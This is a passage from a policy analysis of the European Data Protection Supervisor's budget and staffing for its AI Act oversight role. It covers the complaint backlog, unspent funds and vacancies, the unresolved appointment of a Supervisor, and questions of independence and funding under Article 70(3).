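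### The case for restraint

The Commission and the Council of the European Union consider the administrative budget as a whole. The 2027 draft budget left no room under the ceiling for administrative spending, and the Council proposed using €398.73 million of special flexibility funds so that the institutions could meet their legal obligations. Hiring an official also commits the EU to paying a salary for decades and then a pension. If the EDPS gets an exception for a new law, other institutions with new laws to apply can ask for one too.

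The EDPS's own results offer some support for restraint on its resources. In 2025 it met every performance target except the one for social media followers, and it carried out six audits against a target of five. However, none of the targets covers complaint handling, where the EDPS is falling behind, and Parliament has urged it to add targets for this.

Cost is a weak argument against a larger EDPS. A 10% increase on the 2027 draft budget would be about €3 million, less than 1% of the extra money the Council wanted to use for administration. The precedent that an increase would set is a stronger objection.

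But the Council already makes exceptions for the EU's decentralised agencies. It limited budget growth to 2% only for those whose work was stable, and left alone the budgets of agencies that were still starting up or had new tasks, apart from Frontex. The EDPS also has new tasks, but its budget falls under the stricter rules for institutions. The Council could treat it like an agency with new tasks without giving up general budget restraint.

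In May 2026 the Supervisor told reporters that the EDPS "has all the tools to guide the EU administration" in using AI. Supporters of restraint could also quote this remark, but it is little evidence that he thought the budget was sufficient, because he was probably talking about powers and working methods. In Schröter's account, he went on to describe the AI Unit and the sandbox, and called the EDPS's advice on draft laws a "tool". He did not mention money or staff numbers there, and two months earlier the EDPS had listed resources among its main challenges.

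### What outsiders have said

The most direct criticism has come from the European Parliament, which found in its discharge decision of April 2026 that the EDPS's resources "remain insufficient" for its AI tasks. It was especially concerned about supervising AI in border control, migration, justice and law enforcement, and about running a sandbox. Parliament adopted the resolution by 528 votes to 59, with 62 abstentions.

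According to Parliament, the AI Unit had two staff in 2024, both moved from elsewhere in the EDPS, and the 2025 budget covered two permanent posts and five contract agents. The 2025 total matches Parisini's figure of seven, and the unit relied mainly on temporary contracts.

The criticism concerned the 2024 financial year and the unit's 2025 staffing, so it did not cover the posts added in 2026. Parliament also shares responsibility for the shortage, although it sought more money for the EDPS for 2026 than the final agreement provided.

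The European Court of Auditors had no findings against the EDPS for 2024, or in its preliminary work on 2025. The auditors checked a sample of salaries, budget reports and a purchase. These checks can show whether the EDPS spent its money properly, but not whether it had enough.

Former regulator Ulrich Kelber, a group of privacy academics, and campaigners who follow Europol have also criticised the EU's treatment of the EDPS, but over its leadership and legal independence rather than its staff for AI.

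### How much work there is

The EDPS can measure its data protection work much better than its AI work. The table shows the complaints it received under data protection law. Inadmissible complaints are those outside its powers, such as complaints about private companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible complaints received | 73 | 108 | 133 |
| Admissible complaints concluded | 58 | 77 | 79 |
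| Inadmissible complaints received | 347 | 555 | 2,725 |

The EDPS's complaint handling is the clearest evidence that its workload has outgrown its staff. Admissible complaints rose by 23% in 2025, but the number it concluded hardly changed. At the end of the year it had 180 open cases, more than two years' work at the 2025 rate.

The fivefold rise in inadmissible complaints may matter less than its size suggests. The EDPS thinks AI tools are partly responsible, because they send people to it even when it has no power to act. It still has to read and answer every complaint, but it has not said how long this takes. All 2,725 would take one person a little less than a working year at half an hour each, or about three people a year at two hours each. The EDPS has published a questionnaire to help people check whether it can deal with their complaint.

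National authorities face the same problem. Lower Saxony's data protection authority received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, according to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026). One reason was that chatbots now write complaints for people who ask about a possible breach. The newsletter recommended using AI to sort incoming complaints, which would cost the EDPS less than hiring people to do it.

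The EDPS's website checks cover only a small share of the sites it supervises. EU institutions run more than 1,300 websites, and the EDPS scanned about 70 in each of three rounds between October 2024 and October 2025. At two rounds a year, checking every site once would take more than nine years. The EDPS wrote the scanning software itself and gives it away, but few institutions run it on their own sites. Persuading them to do so might achieve more than hiring a few extra inspectors.

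None of these figures measures work under the AI Act, but they matter for AI oversight because the EDPS staffed the AI Unit partly with people from its other work, just as complaints were rising.

The EDPS's survey found around 186 AI systems, but the inspection workload depends mostly on how many are high-risk. If, hypothetically, 60 were high-risk and each inspection took two people one month, inspecting each of them once would take ten people a full year. With 20 high-risk systems, it would take between three and four people. An estimate of staff needs therefore means little until the EDPS knows how many systems it must inspect and how long an inspection takes. It drew up its list of 54 tasks before it had done the survey.

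The EDPS would also have more to supervise, under both its data protection and AI mandates, if a new Europol proposal becomes law. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) described a plan to give Europol much wider access to personal data, as part of a broader expansion of AI in policing.

### Vacancies and unspent money

In 2025 the EDPS committed only 90.35% of the budget title that covers the Supervisor and its own staff, leaving about €1.4 million unused. It blamed an unexpectedly high number of vacancies and the delay in appointing a Supervisor. The delay explains only a small part, since the Supervisor's chapter of the budget accounts for less than €180,000 of the unused money.

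About €1 million of it was for officials and temporary agents. At the average cost per post, that would have paid for seven people for a year, almost as many as the official directory listed in the AI Unit that November. The EDPS had filled 92.5% of its authorised posts at the end of 2025, down from 98.8% a year earlier.

The EDPS's unfilled posts are the best evidence against its requests for more, because an authority should normally fill its empty posts before it asks for new ones. In 2026 it had to fill about seven vacancies and 12 new posts, counting those at the EDPB. In 2025 it had recruited only five officials and one temporary agent. Unless it hired about three times as fast in 2026, some of the new posts would have stayed empty.

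By contrast, the EDPS committed 99.18% of its budget for contract agents, leaving only about €22,000. The AI Unit depends heavily on contract agents, so the money left unspent elsewhere does not show that the EDPS failed to find AI specialists. It may have had suitable candidates on its reserve list but too little left in the contract-agent budget to hire them.

More authorised posts would therefore have done little for the EDPS in 2025 unless it could also recruit faster. More money for contract agents could have helped sooner.

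### What the later deadline changes

The postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 helps the EDPS in the short term, because it can finish its procedures, train staff and learn from the sandbox pilot before it has to enforce the most demanding rules. The work should also build up gradually, because many older systems have until 2030 to comply, including some in the areas that particularly worried Parliament.

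But the budget calendar takes away much of the extra time. Parliament and the Council have already adopted the 2027 budget, so the EDPS's next regular chance to ask for posts is its 2028 request, which it will prepare in early 2027. Any new posts would become available in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems start. The EDPS will probably have to begin that work with the staff in its 2027 budget, plus anyone it can move from other tasks.

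Contract agents who joined the AI Unit in 2025 can normally stay until 2031 at the latest, so the EDPS may lose them shortly after the last of the older systems come under the Act. Permanent posts would suit such a long timetable better.

### The missing Supervisor

Wiewiórowski's term ended in early December 2024. In January 2025 Parliament's civil liberties committee held a secret ballot on four candidates. Bruno Gencarelli, a long-time Commission official, received 32 votes, François Pellegrini 30 and Wiewiórowski 26, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. The member states' ambassadors chose Wiewiórowski. Two rounds of negotiations failed because neither side would compromise, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*. Euronews (2025) reported in March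 that another meeting had ended without agreement.

Critics have raised concerns about independence over both Gencarelli's candidacy and the committee's rejection of Wiewiórowski. In September, Euronews (2025) reported that the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, a think tank, and a group of privacy academics had questioned Gencarelli's candidacy. He had spent 12 years in management roles on data protection at the Commission, the largest institution he would have to supervise. Heise's *Too critical?* suggested that the committee may have rejected Wiewiórowski for being too tough, and recalled his decision against the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. This is hard to establish because the ballot was secret, and the governments, whose Council he also supervises, wanted to keep him.

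The dispute was unresolved almost two years later, and on 3 December 2026 the EDPS's website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor. In January a senior EDPS official had said that the choice mattered for the EDPS's "stability and authority", according to Newman (2026), in *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*. Kelber argued in October that such delays damage independent authorities. When he was a caretaker in Germany, the law limited his time in that role to six months.

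The effect on planning is easier to see than any effect on daily work. In 2025, the EDPS was still using its 2020–2024 strategy as its main framework because it considers a new long-term strategy a matter for the next Supervisor. The old strategy predates the AI Act. The two-year AI plan fills part of the gap, but it covers only the AI Act role and cannot be used to decide how to divide staff between AI and data protection.

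The missing strategy has also delayed work on an audit recommendation. In 2023 the Commission's Internal Audit Service examined how the EDPS plans its data protection audits and made a recommendation it rated "very important". The EDPS has since defined which bodies and activities it can audit, started choosing audits by risk and improved its estimates of the staff they need. It still had to adopt a long-term strategy, which it postponed to the end of April 2026. The strategy was originally delayed because there was no new Supervisor, and there was still none by December.

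Parliament and the Council could solve this particular problem without spending anything.

### Independence from the institutions it supervises

The record does not suggest that the Commission has used its role in drafting the budget to retaliate against its supervisor. The EDPS ruled against the Commission over Microsoft 365 in March 2024, and the Commission challenged the decision in court. Four months after the ruling, the Commission proposed a larger budget for the EDPS, although without new posts. It dropped the court case in July 2025, the month the EDPS found that the problems had been fixed.

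The EDPS also depends on the institutions it supervises for everyday services. The Commission's accountant keeps the EDPS's accounts, the Commission's Paymaster Office processes its salaries, and Parliament provides its network and computers. The EDPS regards this cooperation as essential for an authority of its size. About eight FTEs work on its finance, procurement and internal control, and providing the shared services itself would take staff away from supervision. Sharing services is reasonable as long as the providers cannot use them to put pressure on the EDPS.

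A recent judgment weakened the EDPS's legal protection. The dispute began in 2022, when the EDPS ordered Europol to sort or delete large amounts of personal data. Parliament and the Council then changed the law so that Europol could keep processing such data under certain conditions. The EDPS challenged the change, which it believed undermined its independence. CDE Universitat de València (2026) listed the case as C-698/23 P. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge on 17 November 2026, although its Advocate General had supported the EDPS's right to bring it.

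The Court held that the EDPS, unlike the main EU institutions, must show that a law directly affects its own legal position, according to *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026). *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026) explained that the judges did not consider the EDPS a constitutional body of the EU. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish campaign group, concluded that the judgment makes the EDPS meaningless. That goes too far, because the EDPS kept all its powers and the Court did not decide whether the Europol law was valid.

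The case concerned the Europol law, not the EDPS's budget. A budget cut would affect the EDPS more directly than that law did, so the judgment does not necessarily prevent the EDPS from challenging one. But the judgment does make it less certain that the EDPS could protect its budget in court, and the EDPS has to rely more on Parliament's support in the budget negotiations.

### Whether the AI Act guarantees adequate resources

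Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires member states to give their national competent authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. Those authorities must also have enough permanently available staff with the right expertise. This requirement appears to leave out the EDPS, which is not a national authority.

Under Article 3(48) of the AI Act, references to national competent authorities mean the EDPS when the AI systems are used by EU institutions. The requirement to have enough qualified staff therefore seems to apply to the EDPS. It is less clear who must provide the money, because Article 70(3) places that duty on member states, while Parliament and the Council fund the EDPS through the EU budget.

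The EDPS treats the article as relevant to itself and wrote that it had strengthened its expertise "in line with Article 70(3)", but that does not settle who has to pay. Its safer legal argument is that Regulation 2018/1725 requires Parliament and the Council to fund it.

Article 70(3) also requires member states to reassess their authorities' needs every year. It does not require anyone to do the same for the EDPS. Parliament examines those needs in the annual budget discharge, but its decision on the 2024 budget came in April 2026, after the EDPS had prepared its request for 2027.
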